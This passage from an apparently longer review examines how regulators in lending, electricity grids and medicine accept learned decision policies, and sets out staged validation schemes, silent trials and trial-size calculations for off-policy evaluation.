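FHFA (2018) recognised the first problem when it proposed the rule. It reasoned that a new score that performs only as well as the old one on these loans is probably worse, although the bias may be small. The final rule therefore requires later entrants to outperform the score in use. This requirement helps rank scores but does not show the default rate among people the old score excluded.

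The dispute has continued since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published the historical scores. FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* points out that applicants with a Classic FICO score below 620 are almost absent from the data, and estimates that this can reduce Classic FICO's measured performance by up to 15%. *Increasing Mortgage Access for the Creditworthy*, from FICO's competitor VantageScore, argues that comparisons on approved loans ignore about 5 million creditworthy people whom VantageScore's own score can identify. Both companies are defending their products, but they are right that the data leave out people a new policy might approve.

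Choosing a subset of the data can make the bias worse. VantageScore claimed that its 4.0 model predicted up to 49% more defaults than Classic FICO before the pandemic. According to National Mortgage News, an AEI Housing Center analysis traced the most dramatic results to a sample limited to people with FICO scores of 720 or less. Restricting the range of one score makes that score look less predictive, much as the original approvals did.

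### From an approved score to a lending policy

FHFA approved two new credit scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, in October 2022. Both had passed the accuracy tests, but FHFA did not base its decision on them alone. Documents described in National Mortgage News' *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals* show that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had recommended only FICO 10T, and FHFA overruled them.

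FHFA originally planned to require lenders to supply both new scores, so that they could not pick the higher one. In 2025 it decided instead to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0 for each loan. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026), all approved lenders have had that choice since September 2026, after a limited rollout that began in April. Lenders cannot yet use FICO 10T for these loans.

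Letting lenders choose between scores creates a policy that the accuracy tests didn't examine. In the example of 4,000 applicants, lenders who use only one of the scores make 2,000 loans, and 4% default. If lenders can approve anyone with a high score on either model, they make 3,000 loans, and 140 (4.7%) default. Real lenders may be less opportunistic, and FHFA can adjust the rules to limit the risk, but a regulator that approves two models still has to evaluate the policy that combines them.

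The 2019 rule allows Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with FHFA's permission, to run a pilot to test an unapproved score. If a pilot included people below the old cut-off, it would produce outcomes that are missing from the existing records and that reanalysing past loans cannot supply.

### Upstart's no-action letter

In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave a different kind of acceptance to Upstart, an online lender whose software used education and employment history as well as ordinary credit data. It issued a no-action letter, in which its staff said they did not intend to recommend action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB said it was not endorsing the model.

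In return, Upstart compared its model with a hypothetical traditional model on its own applicants. CFPB's *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* reports that Upstart's model approved 27% more people and that the average interest rate on approved loans, including fees, was 16% lower. It approved people with FICO scores from 620 to 660 about twice as often. The CFPB did not repeat Upstart's analyses.

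Comparing approval rates is much easier than OPE because an analyst can count approvals without knowing whether anybody repaid. If 10,000 people apply and the traditional model approves 3,000, a 27% increase means 3,810 approvals. The increase could come from better predictions or from a willingness to accept more defaults. The CFPB's account gives no default rate for the additional borrowers, so it does not show whether they or their lenders were better off.

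Upstart also had to check whether people from different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted equally often. This test is useful, but it can include only people who got a loan. Upstart reported no differences in approvals or prices that required further analysis under its agreement with the CFPB.

The arrangement ended over a proposed model update. The CFPB had renewed the letter for three years in November 2020, on condition that Upstart report significant changes before making them. According to JD Supra's *Fintech Legal Report* (2022), Upstart announced in April 2022 that it wanted to add new variables, and CFPB staff asked for more time to review them. Upstart then asked to end the letter early. In a blog post quoted by Banking Dive, it said it needed to keep its models accurate while the economy was changing.

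The CFPB terminated Upstart's no-action letter in June 2022. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the order also addressed the risk that the public would misunderstand the letter. Upstart could keep lending, but without the letter's protection. An approval tied to one version of a model is awkward when developers retrain the model often. The FDA uses advance plans for device updates to address this problem.

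### Fair-lending law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B forbid discrimination on grounds including race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. A lender may consider age in some cases, such as in a properly designed scoring system that does not penalise older applicants. A lender that rejects an applicant must also give specific reasons or explain how to get them. A low estimate of long-term reward would not be a specific reason, so the lender needs to know which facts about the applicant led to the decision.

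Federal policy has moved away from disparate-impact claims, which concern rules that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group without adequate justification. The OCC stopped examining banks for disparate impact in July 2025, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the disparate-impact test from Regulation B. The Fair Housing Act separately covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that act in 2015.

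Lenders can also face claims under state law. In July 2025 Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over allegations that included unfair effects of its AI underwriting. A high OPE estimate would be no defence against such a claim, because a profitable policy can still discriminate.

### Who approves what on the grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. They become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. Grid operators choose most of their own control-room software. NERC requires the people who operate the system in real time to hold a certificate, but it does not license the software or its policies.

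Remedial action schemes, which detect predetermined problems and respond automatically, are an exception. A scheme might disconnect a power station when two particular lines fail, because the remaining lines could not carry its output. Under standard PRC-012, the owner submits the design and supporting studies to a reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide area of the grid. The owner must resolve the coordinator's objections and get its approval before switching the scheme on.

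This is probably the closest grid precedent for approving a policy. The scheme maps a grid state to an action, and engineers can use simulations to justify it even if the emergency has never happened. After approval, the owner has to analyse each time the scheme operates and each time it fails to operate when it should have. The owner also tests the scheme's equipment periodically, and planners re-evaluate the scheme at least every five years.

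A learned policy would fit this process only if its developer could specify in advance the conditions it acts on. Reviewers can check a rule such as "if lines A and B fail, disconnect generator C" in every relevant case, but they can't do that for a neural network that responds to thousands of measurements. A utility might therefore have to restrict the network to a short list of permitted actions and conditions.

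### Checking simulation models against events

NERC's MOD-033 standard requires grid planners to compare their models with the real network at least every 24 months. They check a model of steady power flows against measurements. They also simulate a local disturbance that occurred on the network, such as the sudden loss of a generator, and compare the result with the recorded response. If no suitable disturbance occurs in that time, they use the next one.

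Suppose the frequency fell from 60 to 59.85 hertz after a power station failed, but the model predicted 59.92. Engineers might find that some generators responded more slowly than their settings implied. MOD-033 requires each planner to write its own guidelines for deciding when a difference is unacceptable and how to resolve it, and does not set a maximum error.

Generator owners must similarly verify models of voltage and power controls under MOD-026 and MOD-027, using a deliberate test or a recorded disturbance, generally every ten years. In 2023 federal regulators ordered NERC to strengthen its standards, including those on models, for solar farms, batteries and other equipment that connects through power electronics.

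These checks strengthen the case for testing a learned controller in a simulator, but they validate the model only under the controls and conditions that produced the measurements. The controller might push the grid into a state that no recorded event reached, and a model that matched one disturbance could still omit a protection setting, as happened in South Australia. A developer would need to show which grid states the controller is likely to cause and which of those the validated events cover.

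### Connecting a power plant

European connection rules combine simulation with physical tests. Under the EU's network code for generators, a large new plant needs three permissions from the network operator. The first allows it to energise its internal equipment. The second allows it to generate for a limited period, normally up to 24 months, while the owner completes the tests. The third allows permanent operation.

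The owner uses tests to show, for example, how the plant changes its output when frequency rises. Simulations cover events that would be dangerous or disruptive to stage, such as a short circuit on the transmission network. The network operator can require a model of the plant, and the owner has to check that model against the test results, so measurements of ordinary behaviour support predictions about rare faults.

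These rules concern how the plant behaves at its connection to the grid, so they can cover a wind farm whose controller uses machine learning. The owner also has to notify the network operator before making a change that might affect compliance, which could include retraining the controller. The network operator needs to know only that the plant will respond safely, so the tests would not show that the controller earns more money or chooses the best output.

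### AI in control rooms

NERC's nonbinding white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations treats AI mainly as support for human operators. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, includes AI in its research plans but has no binding test for accepting a learned control policy.

In May 2025 Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, issued guidance on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem asks energy companies to match their controls to the risk and to remain accountable for what their AI systems do. The guidance covers learned policies in principle, but companies still have to decide what evidence is sufficient. A tool that suggests switching actions to an operator can be tested alongside existing practice, but an autonomous controller needs stronger evidence.

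### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets more specific duties for both sectors. It generally classifies software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. It also classifies AI used as a safety component in running the electricity supply as high-risk, which probably includes a controller that prevents dangerous overloads but not software that only forecasts prices.

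Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, enable logging and human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible. They must also look for gaps in the data that could prevent compliance. If a lender's new policy approved applicants below its old cut-off, the lender would have an obvious gap to report because it has no outcomes for such applicants.

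For both uses, developers can normally assess their own compliance without an outside body. Lenders must also assess a credit scoring system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. These high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

Some protections for borrowers apply sooner. Since 20 November 2026, the EU's new consumer credit directive has let people ask for human intervention and an explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness.

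The AI Act also permits tests in real-world conditions before a high-risk system goes on the market. The authorities must approve the developer's test plan, and a test can normally last up to six months, extendable once by the same length. Six months could be enough to measure approvals or early missed payments, but it would be too short for the 24-month default measure that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used.

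### What the rules require from past records

| Regime | Required evidence from the past | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | Outcomes to compare with predictions, where available | The bank, subject to supervision |
| Basel capital models | At least five years of data for default estimates, from comparable lending | The supervisor |
| US mortgage scores | Loans from at least two points in the economic cycle | Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, with FHFA review |
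| NERC grid models | Measured power flows and a disturbance | The grid planner |
| EU AI Act | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Usually the developer |

None of these regimes specifically requires an estimate of policy value. A lender could include off-policy evaluation in its validation file, and a network operator could consider replay results, but neither kind of evidence would automatically satisfy the rules.

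The data requirements also favour policies close to current practice. Five years of data and two economic periods do not help a lender that wants to approve people it has always rejected. Grid developers are less restricted because they can use a validated simulator to test policies that differ somewhat from those in the records.

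## Proposals for validating a policy in stages

The rules for medical devices, bank lending and power grids do not specify how a developer should move from an off-policy estimate to full use of a policy. Researchers have proposed several routes, and in each, a good estimate only justifies further testing.

### A ladder, a checklist and a set of gates

Zhao proposes six stages of evidence for a healthcare policy, and success at a later stage does not make up for failure at an earlier one. A developer first shows that the decision problem makes clinical sense, then that the records can support the comparison. The third stage is the OPE estimate, and the fourth is a search for plausible conditions under which the policy would fail. The fifth is testing in live use, and the sixth is monitoring after launch.

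The ladder has no numerical pass marks. Zhao proposes an "evidence card" on which developers would state the highest rung reached, the policies they rejected along the way, and the share of decisions with little support in the records. The card would also list treatments the policy must never give. Zhao warns against enforcing these bans only through large penalties in the reward, because software can still learn to give a banned treatment if gains elsewhere outweigh the penalty.

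The checklist in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, the stroke registry study, does include numbers, but it covers only the offline stage:

1. Report an estimate from fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), and do not rely on the learning software's own estimate if it is at least twice as high.
2. Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of the sample.
3. Calculate an E-value for hidden confounding.
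4. Adjust the reward for how ill patients were to begin with.
5. Repeat the analysis with methods other than reinforcement learning.
6. Check whether the results are stable across subgroups.

A regulator would do better to set a maximum width for the confidence interval than a minimum percentage for effective sample size. Ten per cent of 200 patients is 20, which is far too few, while 1% of a million is 10,000, which may be plenty. A developer that fails the second step need not stop. The stroke study's effective sample size was 0.21%, so Rhee relied on FQE.

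Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, are stricter and treat weak data support as a bar to launch. Their policies set minimum prices in online auctions for advertising space. A policy has to pass seven gates:

- a gain when replayed on past auctions
- a gain in a later period, without retuning
- adequate support in the data
- a positive lower confidence bound
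- no large loss on other measures, such as clicks
- enough margin to survive a reaction from bidders
- a live test.

Each gate scores 1 or 0 and the scores are multiplied, so a single failure blocks launch however large the estimated gain. If a policy fails only because it hasn't had a live test, it moves on to one. If the data support is weak, the company has to redesign the policy or change how it logs decisions.

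In replay, the best policy raised revenue per auction by 47.7%, and by 43.9% in the later period. Shekhar and Howard still recommend one to two weeks of logging what the policy would have done, two to four weeks of switching hourly between the old and new rules, and then a gradual launch.

The caution is justified because this policy raises the minimum price only after seeing a bid far above the old minimum. Replay keeps the bids fixed, so hardly any sales can be lost in the replay. Real bidders who noticed the policy would have a reason to bid less, and the gain would disappear if their reaction reduced the new revenue by 32.3%.

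The scheme has a loophole, though. If a developer has no data from a later period, the algorithm counts that gate as passed. A regulator should count missing evidence as a failure.

| What a developer must show | Zhao's ladder | Stroke checklist | Marketplace gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensible decision problem | Clinical reasons for the states, actions and reward | Not covered | Simple rules that staff can inspect |
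| Support in the data | Checks on overlap, confounding and timing | Effective sample size of 10% | Adequate support, or no launch |
| A benefit on past records | Several estimators and simple comparison policies | FQE estimate | Gain in two periods, positive lower bound |
| Robustness | Changes to the reward, subgroups and confounding | E-value, adjusted reward, other methods, subgroups | Limits on other losses, margin for bidders' reactions |
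| Success in live use | Silent, limited and controlled tests | Not covered | Hour-by-hour switching |

None of the three papers tests its scheme against what happened to policies that passed or failed it.

### Policies that stay close to current practice

A developer can also strengthen offline evidence by choosing a policy that the records can be used to evaluate. Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, sort patients into groups using a decision tree that predicts what clinicians will do. Their simplest policy always gives the most common treatment in the patient's group. They tested it on records of rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, scoring survival as 100 and death as −100 in the sepsis data.

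| Policy | Effective sample size, arthritis | Effective sample size, sepsis | Estimated value, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' own decisions | 779 | 2,297 | 71.6 |
| Most common treatment | 406 | 64 | 74.1 |
| Best recorded outcome among the three most common | 17 | 7 | 85.3 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | 3 to 7 | 2 to 19 | 67.3 to 89.3 |
| Random treatment | 1.3 | 1.6 | 97.9 |

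Random treatment had the highest estimated value in sepsis and the smallest effective sample size. The third row shows that limiting a policy to common treatments does not by itself keep enough data usable. Most of the usable data was lost once the policy could pick whichever of three common treatments had the best recorded outcomes.

In sepsis, the most common treatment looked slightly better than current practice, with an implied mortality of 13.0% against 14.2%. But the estimates varied widely across 50 random splits of the data, with the middle half ranging from 66.8 to 82.9. The arthritis result was clearer, with disease activity about 1.8 points lower on a scale where 10 separates low from moderate activity. Hidden confounding could explain some of this. Patients who get an unusual treatment may have a complication that the record omits, which would make the usual treatment look better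 than it is.

In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) let software choose the treatment only where clinicians disagree. In data from 15,653 intensive-care stays, they found 19 types of low-blood-pressure case in which similar patients had received different treatments. Their policies follow usual practice in all other cases. The policies' effective sample sizes were 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice.

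Clinicians could inspect every recommendation because there were only 19. For the two groups with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been beyond help, but other sepsis policies learned to give the same advice from records with almost no untreated critical patients. A large effective sample size did not prevent the problem, and they warn that good estimates do not guarantee that a policy is safe.

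Restricted policies also cannot reveal much beyond current clinical practice. In any hour of septic shock, the most common decision about vasopressin is not to start it. A policy that always followed the majority would therefore rarely start the drug, and could not be used to test the OVISS finding that doctors start it too late.

### Randomising decisions on purpose

Hidden confounding disappears if software picks among acceptable options at random and logs the probabilities. Douglas and colleagues work out which probabilities give the most precise estimate when outcomes are simple successes or failures. For a case of type x, the best probability of choosing action a is proportional to

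π(a|x) × √μ(a,x),

where π is the target policy and μ is the chance of success. Suppose one option succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%. If the target policy picks the better option in 90% of cases, the log should contain it in 96%. If the target policy picks the worse option in 90% of cases, the log should contain that option in 75%.

Choosing good probabilities for selecting items can greatly reduce the data needed. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records that concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records of items chosen uniformly at random.

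The formula is less helpful for a typical treatment policy, which recommends one action in each state, because the best way to collect data on such a policy is to use it. A hospital might instead randomise between options its doctors already consider acceptable, such as starting vasopressin now or reassessing in three hours. This would be a clinical trial and need the same ethical approval as any other, but developers could later use the data to evaluate many rules for choosing between those options.

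The log must also keep the details needed to evaluate the policy. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) show in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that records can safely merge different cases only if each action's importance weight is the same for all of them. Suppose a hospital stores lactate only as "above 2", but a policy starts a drug when lactate is above 4. The records would not show which patients the policy would have treated, and adding more patients would not fix this.

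Ordinary randomised tests can help researchers choose candidates for adaptive experiments, in which software moves people towards the options that seem to be working as results arrive. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, from researchers at the Brazilian bank Itaú, uses past A/B tests to predict whether adapting is worthwhile. In one simulation, where three types of customer responded differently to two offers, adaptive methods produced 346 to 352 successes in 500 attempts, against 231 to 234 for fixed rules. When nothing was known about the customers, always making the better offer did as well as adapting.

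OPE correctly separated these situations but ranked the good adaptive methods less reliably. One reason is that OPE evaluates a fixed rule, whereas an adaptive method keeps changing as it learns. The researchers recommend OPE for coarse screening.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the policy runs on live data but nobody sees its recommendations. This exposes practical faults that can go unnoticed in tests on old records, such as when a policy relies on measurements taken after the decision it has to make.

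*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends freezing the model during the silent trial and measuring missing data, delays and how often patients differ from those in the training data. A silent trial also shows how often the policy would disagree with local doctors, and a policy that rarely disagrees can bring little benefit.

Silent trials are most informative for predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which software predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. The hospital could compare each prediction with the patient's actual stay. A treatment policy still needs OPE wherever it disagrees with the doctors. The developer can repeat the estimate on the trial's patients,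 which removes any luck from choosing the policy on earlier patients but not hidden confounding.

A regulator that requires a silent trial would have to define it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found inconsistent terminology and no formal guidance. Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because the software may flag a patient in danger while staff cannot see the warning. The protocol should specify in advance when someone must tell staff about a warning.

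### Showing the advice to clinicians

The next step is to let a few clinicians see the recommendations and decide whether to follow them. This can reveal problems that a silent trial cannot, including confusing displays, too many alerts, overridden advice and excessive trust.

The rate at which clinicians follow the software's advice is hard to interpret without knowing which advice they follow. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that high agreement may mean that staff rely on the software appropriately or that they rely on it too much.

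Suppose a policy recommends a change of treatment for 1,000 patients. The change lowers the risk of death by 5 percentage points for 800 of them and raises it by 10 points for the other 200. If clinicians follow all the advice, the policy prevents 40 deaths and causes 20. If they reject only the harmful advice, it prevents 40 and causes none. If they follow all the harmful advice but only half of the helpful advice, it prevents 20 and causes 20. An OPE estimate that assumes clinicians follow all the advice would be the same in all three cases.

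To detect excessive trust, a hospital can ask clinicians to record their plan before they see the advice. Independent reviewers who do not know what happened to the patient then judge the advice. If clinicians abandon their own plan as readily for poor advice as for good, they are trusting the software too much. The developer can also have the policy make no recommendation when the records offer little support for one, and see whether staff cope well without one.

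### Randomising moments, hospitals or patients

Determining whether patients benefit from the advice requires a comparison group, which can be created in several ways. Observing clinicians use the advice is not enough, because patients might have had the same outcomes without it.

A micro-randomised trial randomises the same person many times. If an app decides five times a day whether to send a prompt to exercise, 100 people produce 21,000 randomised decisions in six weeks. Researchers can then see whether prompts work better at certain times and whether people start ignoring them. Zhao credits HeartSteps, a series of studies of physical activity, with helping to establish the design. The design suits outcomes that appear quickly, such as steps taken in the next half hour, but improving these does not prove better long-term health. It is unsuitable for deciding when to start a drug whose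 effects last for days, or for an outcome such as death that may follow dozens of decisions.

In a staggered rollout, hospitals adopt the policy on different dates, in random order. This design can reveal effects on a whole unit that a trial randomising individual patients could miss. For example, software that requests more monitoring may help one patient while taking a nurse away from another. A staggered rollout also makes doctors less likely to apply what they learn from the software to patients in the comparison group. The analysis has to allow for trends over time, because deaths may be falling for other reasons.

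Randomising whole hospitals takes more patients than randomising individuals, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. In a simple trial where half the hospitals use the policy, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of patients per hospital and r is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of only 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

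Randomising individual patients is usually the most efficient way to find out whether a policy reduces deaths. It compares care with and without the software, including every override and mistake.

### A programme with numbers

A hospital network treats 2,400 patients with septic shock a year, and 30% of them die. OPE suggests that a new policy would reduce mortality to 27%.

The network starts with a five-month silent trial of 1,000 patients. Key measurements arrive too late for 50 of them, so engineers have to fix the data feed. The policy disagrees with the doctors about 500 patients, so it would have to lower mortality among them by 6 points to lower overall mortality by 3 points. The developer should explain why such a large effect is plausible before going further.

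Doctors then use the advice for 300 patients, and none has a serious drug reaction. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. A rate near 1% is therefore still possible, and would mean around 24 serious reactions a year across the network. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 patients without a reaction.

This calculation works only for harms that are rare without the policy. About 90 of the 300 patients would be expected to die under usual care, and the margin of error on their mortality is about 5 percentage points. The limited test therefore cannot show whether the policy raises or lowers mortality.

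For a randomised trial with an 80% chance of detecting the expected benefit, the number of patients in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With p₁ at 30% and p₂ at 27%, n is about 3,550. If every eligible patient enrols, the trial takes three years.

The estimate of 27% mortality applies if doctors follow all the advice. If they follow 60% of it and the benefit shrinks in proportion, mortality falls only to 28.2%. The trial would then need about 10,000 patients per group and more than eight years. Measuring how doctors respond to the advice for a few months first could keep the network from starting a trial that is much too small.

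The silent trial also suggests a way to randomise fewer patients. Doctors could record their plan first, and the network could randomise only the patients for whom the policy's recommendation differs from that plan. If mortality in this half is also 30%, detecting a 6-point fall requires about 860 patients per group. This design is simple for a single decision but awkward for a policy that revises its advice every hour.

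### Counting the offline estimate as patients

Another way to shrink the trial is to combine its result with the OPE estimate. If the estimate is as precise as a trial with 1,775 patients per group, the new trial needs 1,775 per group, half the original number, and the final result is the average of the two. The records would need an effective sample size of roughly 860 to justify that weight, far more than the 25 in one of the sepsis studies.

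If the policy lowers mortality by 3 points and OPE estimated this correctly, the smaller trial has an 88% chance of success. But if the policy does nothing and hidden confounding produced the whole 3-point estimate, the combined result will still count as significant if the trial shows a benefit of only 1.2 points, which could easily happen by chance. The chance of approving a useless policy then rises from 2.5% to about 22%.

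Giving the records a quarter of that weight reduces the chance to 4.5%, but the trial then needs about 3,100 patients per group, which is only a small reduction. Statisticians can also lower the weight automatically if the trial and the records give different results. This helps when the bias is large, but a small trial may not detect a moderate bias.

Past records can reduce the number of patients a trial needs without this risk. Before treatment begins, an analyst can use them to predict each patient's chance of dying, and later adjust the trial results for that prediction. If the prediction explains 20% of the variation in deaths, the trial needs roughly 20% fewer patients. A poor prediction gives a smaller reduction but does not make an ineffective policy look effective, because randomisation still determines who gets the policy.

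### Is the delay worth it?

The full sequence would be a large change from current practice. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that prospective trials support fewer than 10% of FDA-approved AI devices. Patients may also die while a useful policy is still being tested.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the sepsis policy lowers mortality by 3 points, a 40% chance that it does nothing and a 20% chance that it raises mortality by 3 points. Using it for everyone immediately would save about 14 lives a year on average. In a three-year trial, only half the patients would get the policy, so it would save about 22 fewer lives on average than immediate use. But the network would then adopt the policy only if the trial was positive, which would save about 23 lives a year on average instead of 14. This would make up the difference two and a half years after the trial.

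These probabilities are invented, but they show that the case for a trial depends partly on how long the policy will stay in use. If hospitals replace the software every year, the trial may not be worth running. Developers could reasonably object that any trial result will be out of date before it appears.

That objection is weaker when updates are small. If a new version changes treatment for 2% of patients, it can't shift overall mortality by more than 2 percentage points, although it could matter greatly to those patients. A change control plan could allow updates below a set limit and require a new trial for larger ones. The network could also keep a randomly chosen 10% of patients on the previous version after each update. With 240 patients a year in that group, the margin of error would be about 6 points, so the comparison would detect only very large failures.

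Low-risk policies need less validation before launch. Zhao accepts cautious learning in live use for low-risk messages, but wants prior evidence and close oversight for drugs and devices. The marketplace scheme takes three to six weeks before a gradual launch, which is reasonable when the company can restore the old prices within minutes. On a power grid, a live test can't establish how likely a blackout is, because a year without one is compatible with a rate of up to three a year. Most of the evidence there has to come from simulation.

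Whether a decision is reversible can also depend on how often the policy repeats it. Skipping one phone call to a patient does little harm, and staff can call the next day. A policy that skips the same patients every week because they rarely answered in the past may leave them without care for months.
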